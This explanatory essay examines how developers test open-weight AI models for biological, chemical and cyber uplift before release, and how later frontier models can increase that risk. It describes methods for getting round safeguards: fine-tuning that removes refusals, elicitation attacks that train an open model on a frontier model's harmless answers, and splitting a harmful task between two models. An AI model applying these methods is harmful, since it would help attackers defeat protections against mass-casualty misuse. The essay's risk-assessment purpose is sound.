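# Testing open-weight models for dangerous uplift before release while frontier models keep improving

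## Open weights, uplift and the problem of later frontier models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies that publish such models, including Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China and Amazon in the United States, give up control over the copies. A developer therefore has to find out before release whether its model would give real help to someone attempting a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers call this help uplift and estimate it with methods ranging from exam-like questions to trials with human volunteers. All of these methods assess the model as it was when tested. Frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, improve every few months, and an attacker can use a newer one to make an older open-weight model more dangerous than the tests found.

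### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in these calculations, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts them gradually until the output fits the training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, identify the weights as the most important component for governance, because whoever has them can repurpose the model. Outsiders can change a model once its weights are released, but they usually cannot rebuild it from scratch, because most "open" releases leave out the training data and much of the code.

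The usual way to change an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. Fine-tuning continues from where the developer's training stopped, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Developers use fine-tuning to make a model decline harmful requests. A model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, from enormous quantities of text. The developer later trains it on examples in which the correct response to a dangerous question is a refusal. This changes when the model answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI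 systems* reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these defences as somewhat more durable. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted several hundred training steps. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs offer even less protection, because a person running the model at home can leave them out.

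A sturdier defence is to keep hazardous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. But Casper and colleagues point out that a model from the same project, which lacked knowledge of biological threats, could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. The defence therefore works only until someone supplies the missing knowledge, which they could get from a stronger model.

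### Uplift, baseline and threshold

An AI model's uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success over a baseline, which is what the same people could achieve with everything else available at the same date. In a hypothetical test, a hundred people who have never picked a lock get an hour, a cheap set of picks and internet access to open a locked front door. Twenty succeed, so the baseline is twenty per cent. If a hundred similar people have the same resources plus an AI coach, and thirty-five succeed, the coach's uplift is fifteen percentage points.

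Suppose the company had announced before the trial that it would sell the coach only to licensed locksmiths if more than half of novices could open a door with its help. The company would then have set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold release. The coach's result of thirty-five per cent is below that threshold.

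These results can change even if the coach stays the same. Better free videos next year would raise the baseline and might shrink the uplift. A new gadget that works only in combination with the coach would increase the uplift, and could raise the success rate above fifty per cent. There is a separate dispute about whether the company should be responsible only for the fifteen points that its product adds (the marginal risk) or for everything people can do once it is on sale (the absolute risk).

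*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the non-profit-style enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends a lower threshold for dangerous capability in an open-weight release than in a model behind a company's own service. The rationale is that a closed model reaches the public with its monitoring and refusals in place, while the relevant capability of an open one is whatever a well-resourced outsider can extract by fine-tuning it.

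### One decision instead of many

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. After outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the weights, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

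A developer that serves its own model can keep revising its release decision. It can retest the model when a new attack appears, tighten the filters, check who its customers are, close an account or withdraw the product. A developer that publishes weights decides once, using the evidence it has then. Tse and colleagues describe such releases as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. A corrected version helps only if the people running the old one choose to switch. Licence terms do little to restore control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

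The developer keeps some influence after publication. Taking down the official download slows the spread of a model, and a safer, better successor may draw users away from it, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. Neither would stop a determined attacker who already has a copy.

Some companies now run a trial period before releasing a model's weights, a step they cannot reverse. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The American company Thinking Machines first offered its newest model with closed weights on its own fine-tuning platform, and said it would publish the weights only after external safety testing was complete (Thinking Machines, 2026, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*). During such a period, the company can watch for misuse, revoke access and still decide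 not to release the weights. Moonshot's twelve days may be long enough to notice a pattern of abuse, but they are much too short to learn what next year's frontier models will make possible.

### How a later frontier model changes older weights

A stronger model can make weights that are already public more dangerous by producing outputs to train them on, handling parts of a task alongside them, or doing the engineering that fine-tuning requires.

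An open-weight model stripped of its refusals will attempt any task, but it typically lacks the scientific knowledge to give coherent instructions for making a chemical weapon. A frontier model has more of that knowledge, but its safeguards keep it from giving the instructions. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can combine the first model's lack of refusals with the second model's knowledge. The attacker fine-tunes the open-weight model on the frontier model's answers to harmless questions, which makes it better at a harmful task. They call this an elicitation attack. In their chemistry experiments, it closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the models, and newer frontier models produced larger gains in the same open-weight model. The frontier model's developer sees only harmless-looking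 questions, and closing the attacker's account after training doesn't help because the attacker no longer needs access.

An attacker can also divide a harmful project between two models without changing the open-weight model's weights. The attacker sends the difficult parts that look harmless to a frontier model and uses the open-weight model for the parts that a safeguarded service would refuse. According to Kaunismaa and colleagues, Erik Jones and two co-authors showed in 2025 that such a pair can complete malicious tasks that neither model can complete alone. The attacker depends on the frontier service throughout the project, which gives the company running it some chance of noticing. But testing the open-weight model alone would give the same score before and after a better frontier model is released, even though the pair would have become more dangerous.

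The engineering route concerns who can do the fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues observe that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. They sort potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. An AI model that can plan a training run and write and debug the code would let people in the lower tiers do work that now requires the skills of the higher tiers.

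Closed models have recently become much better at this kind of work. In a comparison Amazon (2026) published with its Ergo model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5 on FrontierML, a benchmark of ordinary machine-learning tasks, while its predecessor Opus 4.8 scored 16.9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 6.4. These scores do not establish that a novice with such an assistant could retrain a very large model for harm, since the assistant might refuse and cannot supply the computers. But the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 29.6, well above both older closed models, so some of the engineering help is already available from weights that no company can withdraw. Only one competent team needs to succeed, because it can publish its modified model for others to download.

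The first of these routes has the most direct measurements. The engineering route is largely inferred from general benchmarks, but it could matter more because it would also make the other forms of modification easier.

### Testing with later models in mind

Kaunismaa and colleagues end their paper with two suggestions, though they add that "neither strategy is perfect". Companies that run frontier models could restrict scientific capabilities to vetted users or check their customers' identities. Developers who publish model weights could test for uplift before release "while accounting for frontier improvements".

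A hypothetical example shows why the second suggestion requires more than an ordinary test. Suppose an open-weight model scores 30 on a scale of dangerous capability where the threshold is 50, and fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers closes two-fifths of the gap between their scores. If the stronger model scores 60, fine-tuning raises the open-weight model to 42, and the developer releases it. A year later, a new model scores 90, and fine-tuning on its answers raises the same released weights to 54. Fine-tuning now takes the model over the threshold, even though the developer's measurements were correct and the attack has become no more efficient.

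The proposal is one sentence long and does not specify how far ahead a developer should look, which future model it should assume as the teacher, or how much uncertainty is too much. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaunismaa and colleagues advise defenders to reassess the uplift from elicitation attacks frequently. This is sound advice for a company that serves its own model, because it can act on a bad result. A company that has published its weights can repeat the test and warn people about the outcome, but it has already made the decision that the test should have informed. Any allowance for later models therefore has to be part of the assessment before release, when those models do not yet exist.

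### Who releases, and what they can find out

The question is pressing because strong open-weight models now appear often and close behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models. Ergo, which Amazon released two days earlier, led among American open-weight models. Other current releases include Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and the Inkling models from Thinking Machines. Chinese open models alone have been downloaded more than ten billion times, according to government figures in People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

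Commercial motives help to explain why a company would give away such an expensive model. When Moonshot unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, spreading it far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure.

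The easiest evidence to gather before release comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. They measure what a model does as supplied. To estimate what an attacker could make it do, a developer can try malicious fine-tuning, in which it trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible and tests the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal benchmarks, examinations by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study that removed refusals from the company's first Inkling models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. That conclusion rests on a comparison with models available at the time and does not establish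 how much capability the Inkling models could gain from training on a later frontier model's outputs.

Experiments that use a stronger model as teacher address that gap more directly, at least for teachers that already exist. Trials with human participants measure uplift itself by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. For future frontier models, a developer can only project from the trend in earlier results.

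The remaining evidence comes from observing models after release, which can reveal uses that no one thought to test. In October 2026, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which the model turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases.

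## Uplift compared with what, for whom and at what date

The hypothetical lock-picking trial gave a single figure for uplift because it compared similar people with the same tools at the same time. A developer testing an open-weight model has to decide who the attacker is, what else that attacker can use and which date matters. Changing any of these choices can make the same model's uplift several times larger or smaller.

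### Success with and without the model

Take one kind of attacker, one harmful task and one date, t. Let A(t) be the attacker's chance of success with the open-weight model and everything else available at that date, and let B(t) be the chance with everything else alone. The model's uplift is the difference:

U(t) = A(t) − B(t)

"Everything else" includes search engines, textbooks, other open-weight models and the answers a safeguarded frontier service will give. It also includes the defences an attacker faces, such as DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. To estimate risk from these chances, an analyst also needs to know how many people would try and how much damage a successful attack would do. If those stay constant, absolute risk rises and falls with A(t), and marginal risk with U(t).

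Frontier progress tends to raise an attacker's chance of success both with and without a given open-weight model. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 20% chance of success without the model and a 30% chance with it when it is released. A year later, a better frontier service has raised these figures to 45% and 50%. The model's uplift has halved, from ten percentage points to five, so its marginal risk has fallen. But the absolute risk has risen, because an attacker with the model now has a 50% chance of success rather than 30%.

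The margin can also grow if elicitation attacks make a better frontier model more useful to attackers who have the open weights than to those who don't, because A(t) then rises faster than B(t). Stricter refusals by frontier models can increase the open-weight model's uplift too, because they limit what attackers could do without it.

### Two models together

Suppose an attacker might have an open-weight model, access to a safeguarded frontier model, both or neither. The success rates below are illustrative.

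| | No frontier model | Safeguarded frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model | 10% | 15% |
| Open-weight model | 20% | 40% |

Testers report an uplift of 10 points if they ignore the frontier model and compare the two figures in the left-hand column, or 25 points if they include it and compare the figures on the right. Both measurements are correct, but the right-hand column describes any attacker who can open an account with a frontier service.

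People with neither model succeed 10% of the time. The frontier model alone adds 5 points and the open-weight model alone adds 10, so an attacker with both would succeed 25% of the time if the contributions added up. The actual rate with both is 40%. The extra 15 points come from combining the models, because one has the knowledge and the other doesn't refuse to apply it.

This complicates a recommendation by Tse and colleagues, who would base a developer's precautions on how capable the release is compared with closed models. Under their proposal, models well below the frontier would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community. But the open-weight model in the table could be far worse at science than the frontier model and still add 25 points, mainly because it doesn't refuse requests. Ranking the two models by their separate scores would not reveal that gain.

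Now suppose a rival developer has already published another open-weight model, and attackers who combine it with the same frontier model succeed 35% of the time. The baseline for the new release then rises from 15% to 35%. If having both open-weight models is no better than having the stronger one, the success rate after the release is still 40%, so the new model's uplift shrinks from 25 points to 5, even though its weights and what an attacker can do with them haven't changed.

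### Which release caused the gain

In the earlier, simpler case without the rival, if the frontier model comes out first, it raises success from 10% to 15%, and the open-weight model then adds 25 points. If the open-weight model comes out first, it adds 10 points and the frontier model then adds 20. The total increase is 30 points in either order, but whichever company releases second appears to cause most of it.

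Suppose each company tests only its own model, and the frontier company reports 5 points while the open-weight developer reports 10. Half of the 30-point increase then appears in neither company's results. Averaging over the two possible orders would assign 17.5 points to the open-weight model and 12.5 to the frontier model. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility after the fact, but neither company can use it to predict what its next decision will change.

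The rival model makes responsibility even harder to assign. Removing the new model would lower the success rate from 40% to 35%, removing only the rival would leave it at 40%, and removing both would lower it to 15%. Each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, although the two releases together raise the success rate by 25 percentage points.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), describes a legal parallel. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that their own precautions would not have prevented the illness, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

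Whichever company is responsible, only the frontier company can restrict access to its model once someone discovers the combination. The open-weight developer therefore has more reason to look for such combinations before release.

### The argument for counting only the margin

Many developers and researchers nevertheless think a release decision should depend on the margin. The most careful version of the case comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technology. They ask analysts to work through six steps, which can be read as the premises of an argument:

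1. A claim about danger has to name a threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Most such threats exist already. Criminals sent phishing emails long before they had language models.
3. Society already has defences against them, such as spam filters and criminal law, and these work against AI-assisted attacks too.
4. The model's contribution is whatever it adds to this situation, and analysts need evidence of it. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing.
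5. Defenders will adapt, sometimes using the same models, so the analysis should allow for new defences.
6. The result depends on assumptions about attackers and about future technology, which analysts should state.

If the evidence at the fourth step is weak and defenders can deal with any remaining risk, the release adds little risk. Withholding the model would then deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits without making anyone much safer.

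The method can also produce unfavourable verdicts. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders already had good tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person and existing defences were poor. They also found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined, so those six could not establish an increase in risk on their own. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) singles out an MIT study as a cautionary example because it did not compare its results with closed models or web search.

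The low rating for software flaws in 2024 assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. Such assumptions can quickly become outdated. In April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access, so they had the better tool for a while. But the 2024 rating is weak evidence about an open-weight model with similar abilities.

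Kapoor and colleagues did not present their method as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It has no procedure for weighing benefits against risks, and it covers only threats that someone has thought of. It also lets analysts choose the baseline, which may be the present situation or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model through a controlled service.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that already includes the most dangerous available models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models, which lets analysts estimate the baseline from historical incidents and expert judgement. In the example with the rival, the new model and its predecessors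 have a combined uplift of 30 points over a baseline without AI, while the new model has an uplift of 5 points over a baseline with all existing models. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could reach the wrong conclusion.

### Small additions and a rising total

A baseline that includes existing models rises with every release. For example, a rule might allow any open-weight release that adds no more than 5 percentage points to attackers' success rate. If attackers succeed 15% of the time with the frontier service alone, five developers could publish models that raise the rate in turn to 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and every release would pass. A single model that raised the rate from 15% to 40% would fail, although attackers would end up in the same position.

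OpenAI acknowledged this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It judged that its gpt-oss model would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, but warned that developers should also consider absolute risk. Otherwise a series of releases could reach OpenAI's "high" or "critical" levels of danger without any one of them making a clear jump. If so, even an accurate finding that a release adds little risk is not enough to show that the release is acceptable.

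*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging open-weight releases against earlier open-weight releases, calling it "a slippery slope". The forum essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company can shrink each margin by releasing more often, in smaller steps. Limiting how fast the margin may grow would prevent this if there were only one company, but if ten companies each added 1% in a month, the total would still grow by about 10%.

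According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), shifting baselines can allow absolute risk to build up across the industry undetected. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, each open-weight release becomes a lasting part of the baseline for later ones.

When Thinking Machines assessed its Inkling models, it called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. A model that matches its predecessor's test scores but runs on much cheaper computers could give many more people the same help. The company concluded that Inkling did not meaningfully broaden access either, because people could already download models of similar or greater strength.

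That is a more complete measure, but still only of the margin. It would detect a cheap model that spreads an old capability to new users, but not the five releases in the example above if each were only slightly more capable and slightly easier to use than the one before.

### What a limit on absolute risk would block

The obvious alternative is to set a ceiling on absolute risk, regardless of how much a release adds to it. Suppose the ceiling is a 30% success rate, and attackers can already reach 40% with a published model. The ceiling would forbid a second developer from releasing a model that also takes them to 40%, although an attacker who knows about the first model would gain nothing from the second. Researchers, companies and defenders would lose whatever the second model would have offered them. The rule would keep blocking such releases indefinitely, because no later decision can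 remove the first model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring marginal risk for existing threats that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for threats it creates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a standard fixed at one date could put a developer at a disadvantage if others continue with weaker safeguards. Catastrophes are rare, so analysts have little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, and Williams and colleagues consider it easier to compare models.

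This is a strong reply where the second model really does change nothing. Williams and colleagues examined what that would require in a closely related case, in which a company wants to relax its safeguards because a competitor offers a similar model with weaker ones. They set out three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same:

- Attackers know that the competitor's model can help them.
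- They can switch to it without much trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely to hold. The same doubts apply to a second open-weight model. An attacker may try a famous company's model but never have heard of an obscure one, or may have computers that can run only one of the two. Two open-weight models with different strengths may also work better together, in which case the 40% total in my example would be too low.

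*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. A developer can avoid this by adding future frontier models to A(t) as well as B(t), so that A(t) covers what attackers could do with the new weights and those models together. Adding them only to B(t) makes the margin appear to vanish.

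Neither measure can replace the other. In the example with the rival, the 5-point margin shows how little withholding the newest model would achieve by itself. The 40% total measures the current danger, and the 30-point rise measures how much that danger has grown since attackers had neither kind of model. A developer that publishes all three figures makes a series of small increases much harder to miss.

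### Uplift for whom

All these percentages depend on assumptions about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes with four or five levels each. The two profiles below are illustrative combinations of Zhang's levels.

| Attribute | Novice acting alone | Well-funded team |
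|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into existing services | Can modify a model's weights |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Can carry out work and solve problems independently |
| Organisation | One person | 12 to 30 people with defined roles |
| Equipment and infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Its own purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
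| Time | One week to one month | More than six months |

A novice cannot run a large open-weight model, let alone fine-tune one, so publishing the weights helps a novice only if someone else offers the model through a simple interface. A skilled team can run the model, retrain it and combine it with a frontier service, but its members already know much of what they could learn from the model.

Suppose the model raises the novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and the team's from 40% to 60%. The novice has the larger relative increase, 100% against 50%. The team has the larger absolute increase, 20 percentage points against 1. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using the absolute difference, on the grounds that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

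The number of attackers also matters. With these figures, a hundred novices would produce one additional success on average, and so would five teams. Zhang's attributes describe what attackers can do, but not how many there are or what they want. Some of the evidence behind the levels suggests that expensive plots are rare. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. But the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, in 2026 dollars, on its sarin programme, so a developer cannot leave out the well-funded team.

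The two kinds of attacker can also be linked, because novices can use a model that a team has modified and published. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, while its "high" threshold for biology covers help to novices. A profile should therefore specify who modifies the model and who then uses it.

Companies' descriptions of attackers are often much vaguer than this. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Amazon's biological and chemical threshold refers to someone who is not a subject expert, G42's to someone who has studied introductory biology, and OpenAI's to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing on the subject.

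Zhang writes that when two developers assume different attackers, each is measuring "a delta against a different zero". One might report 1 point of uplift and the other 20 for equally dangerous models, because one recruited beginners and the other specialists. A vague label such as "moderately capable" can also hide differences that call for separate tests. Zhang contrasts a radicalised microbiology student, who knows the science but may need help with planning, with a small criminal group that can use AI well but lacks knowledge of its target. A knowledge quiz would help show how much a model could help the group, but it would miss most of what the student needs.

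The developer has to define the attacker profile before the test because it determines whom to recruit, how long participants get, how much computing they can use and how many failed attempts they may make. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers register their plans in advance so that they cannot choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. A developer that has registered the well-funded team as its attacker cannot switch to the novice when the team's 20-point gain turns out to be too high.

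## Benchmarks and the graders that score them

Most testing starts with benchmarks, which are quicker than recruiting people who fit the developer's definition of an attacker and measuring how much the model helps them. The model does the tasks alone, and the developer treats its score as a proxy for the help an attacker would get. The tasks are usually harmless. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests of gpt-oss as benign proxies for steps that would hold an attacker back. For instance, a model that cannot find the fault in an ordinary laboratory procedure is unlikely to help an attacker fix a failed attempt to grow a pathogen.

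Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails while performing as well as it can probably lacks something an attacker needs. Passing shows only that the model meets one of many requirements.

### Finding the fault in a laboratory protocol

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for its gpt-oss study. It asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols they had used in the lab themselves and that weren't available online. A protocol from a publication qualified only if the scientist had significantly changed several steps. For each protocol, the scientist wrote three short-answer questions about what happens when a step is done wrong. Many of the errors involve physical handling, such as how to break up a tissue sample, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. OpenAI received more than a hundred protocols and kept 52, for a total of 156 questions.

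Twelve other PhD scientists, each with at least a year of laboratory experience, answered one question per protocol to set the human baseline. OpenAI compared the models with the 80th percentile of the scientists' scores, which in a group of twelve is close to the third-best result. A model could therefore beat most of the scientists and still score below that threshold. This matters when the threat is help to novices, who could benefit from an adviser much worse than the third-best scientist.

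The comparison also uses only 52 questions, so each is worth almost two percentage points. A model that answers half of them correctly has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so only large differences between models mean much.

### Working through a mock network

Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into an isolated program or machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text. A cyber range tests a longer chain of actions. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and act on the results, must cross a simulated network of several machines, and each step depends on earlier ones.

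The best-known range is The Last Ones, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that ends with the theft of data from a protected company database. The agent can process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in one run. Testers record how far the agent gets, so even a failed attempt provides some information.

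In July 2026 AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent could finish by methods that a company's security staff would have noticed. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 287 attack chains, each in four versions that differed in the size of the surrounding network. Every model's success rate was about ten percentage points lower in the largest version than in the smallest, even though the agents already knew which services were vulnerable. A score from a small range without active defenders may therefore overstate what an agent could do in a real company's network.

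### What current open-weight models score

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with the company's first open-weight model in November, gives the fullest recent comparison. It covers thirteen open-weight models, including Beam. The human figures below are approximate reference points, because in several of these tests the experts answered only questions from their own fields.

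| Biology benchmark | Human experts | Beam | Best of the thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 107 text questions | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 100 questions | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 200 questions | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology, 96 questions | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

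World-Class Biology requires written answers. Each question in the other three tests lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would get a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand attempts, so luck cannot explain these scores.

All thirteen models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam came first with 61%, but the top five models finished within one point of each other, so its lead added little to what people could already download. Whether that score looks alarming depends on whether risk is judged in absolute terms, against the experts, or in marginal terms, against the other models, and that choice is disputed.

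Reflection AI tested models on cybersecurity with 50 unpublished challenges from the testing company Irregular. The two strongest models solved 31. Most models solved nearly all the easy challenges, but none solved more than six of the fourteen hard ones, and only one model solved the single expert challenge.

Results on ranges have changed quickly. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three newer ranges with stronger security and described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach that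 level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is saturated when models score too highly for it to tell them apart. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. AISI built harder ranges in response, and within eight months GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, even though AISI had not planted a route into the network. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

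A result that jumps from no successes to all successes gives very little warning. OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss study had the opposite problem. Every model scored zero on its five ranges unless it received hints, so the scores did not show which model was closest to succeeding.

Some biology tasks are also close to saturated, while others are not. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets agents practical computer tasks because many widely used biology benchmarks only pose short-answer or multiple-choice questions. One task is to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble. In Reflection AI's tests, eleven of the thirteen models solved each of its ten examples at least once in three attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) classes the Virology Capabilities Test as unsaturated because frontier models score around 52%.

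That headroom is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't help a developer that planned to use the expert score as its safety threshold, because current open-weight models score well above it. The developer must then argue that high scores don't mean a model provides dangerous help, which the benchmark cannot settle. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe".

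### From a score to uplift

Several faults can make a benchmark score too high or too low. Leaked answers make it too high. If a model's training data contained the questions or close variants, the model can answer from memory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists this problem, known as contamination, among the weaknesses of capability tests. Unpublished material such as the TroubleshootingBench protocols reduces the risk. OpenAI's agents could also search the web during hacking challenges, so the company blocked sites with published solutions and pages that contained the answers, and it saw no cheating. It left out its fine-tuned model's scores on the school and college challenges because it had trained the model on those challenges.

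Refusals make a model look less capable. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer them. The score reflects safety training that an attacker can undo, not what the model knows. Reflection AI reported refusals separately for World-Class Biology but counted them as wrong answers on the three multiple-choice tests.

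Scores also depend on the software around the model. Reflection AI says its hacking score reflects the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, as much as the model itself. It had not tuned its harness for cybersecurity and expects that a stronger one would raise the score. Some models also copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring program would have treated correct answers as missing if Reflection AI had not removed the sign.

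Small samples also make these scores noisy. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The number of attempts also affects what a score means for an attacker. On an ABC-Bench task that tests whether an agent can get a DNA sequence past screening software, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best attempt out of three averaged 51.6%. An attacker benefits from the higher figure only if they can recognise a good answer. Otherwise, their results will be closer to the average.

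The largest gap in these benchmarks is that they don't test what people can do with a model's help. Reflection AI acknowledges that passing the software checks on a DNA design does not show that a supplier would accept the order or that anyone could assemble the pieces. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that most earlier biology benchmarks tested a model with a single query. Real users ask follow-up questions, misread good advice and follow bad advice. A benchmark also has no baseline group, so it cannot measure uplift. A model that scores 52% on virology might greatly improve a novice's chances, or might not help at all because the novice cannot use a pipette.

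### Models that recognise a test

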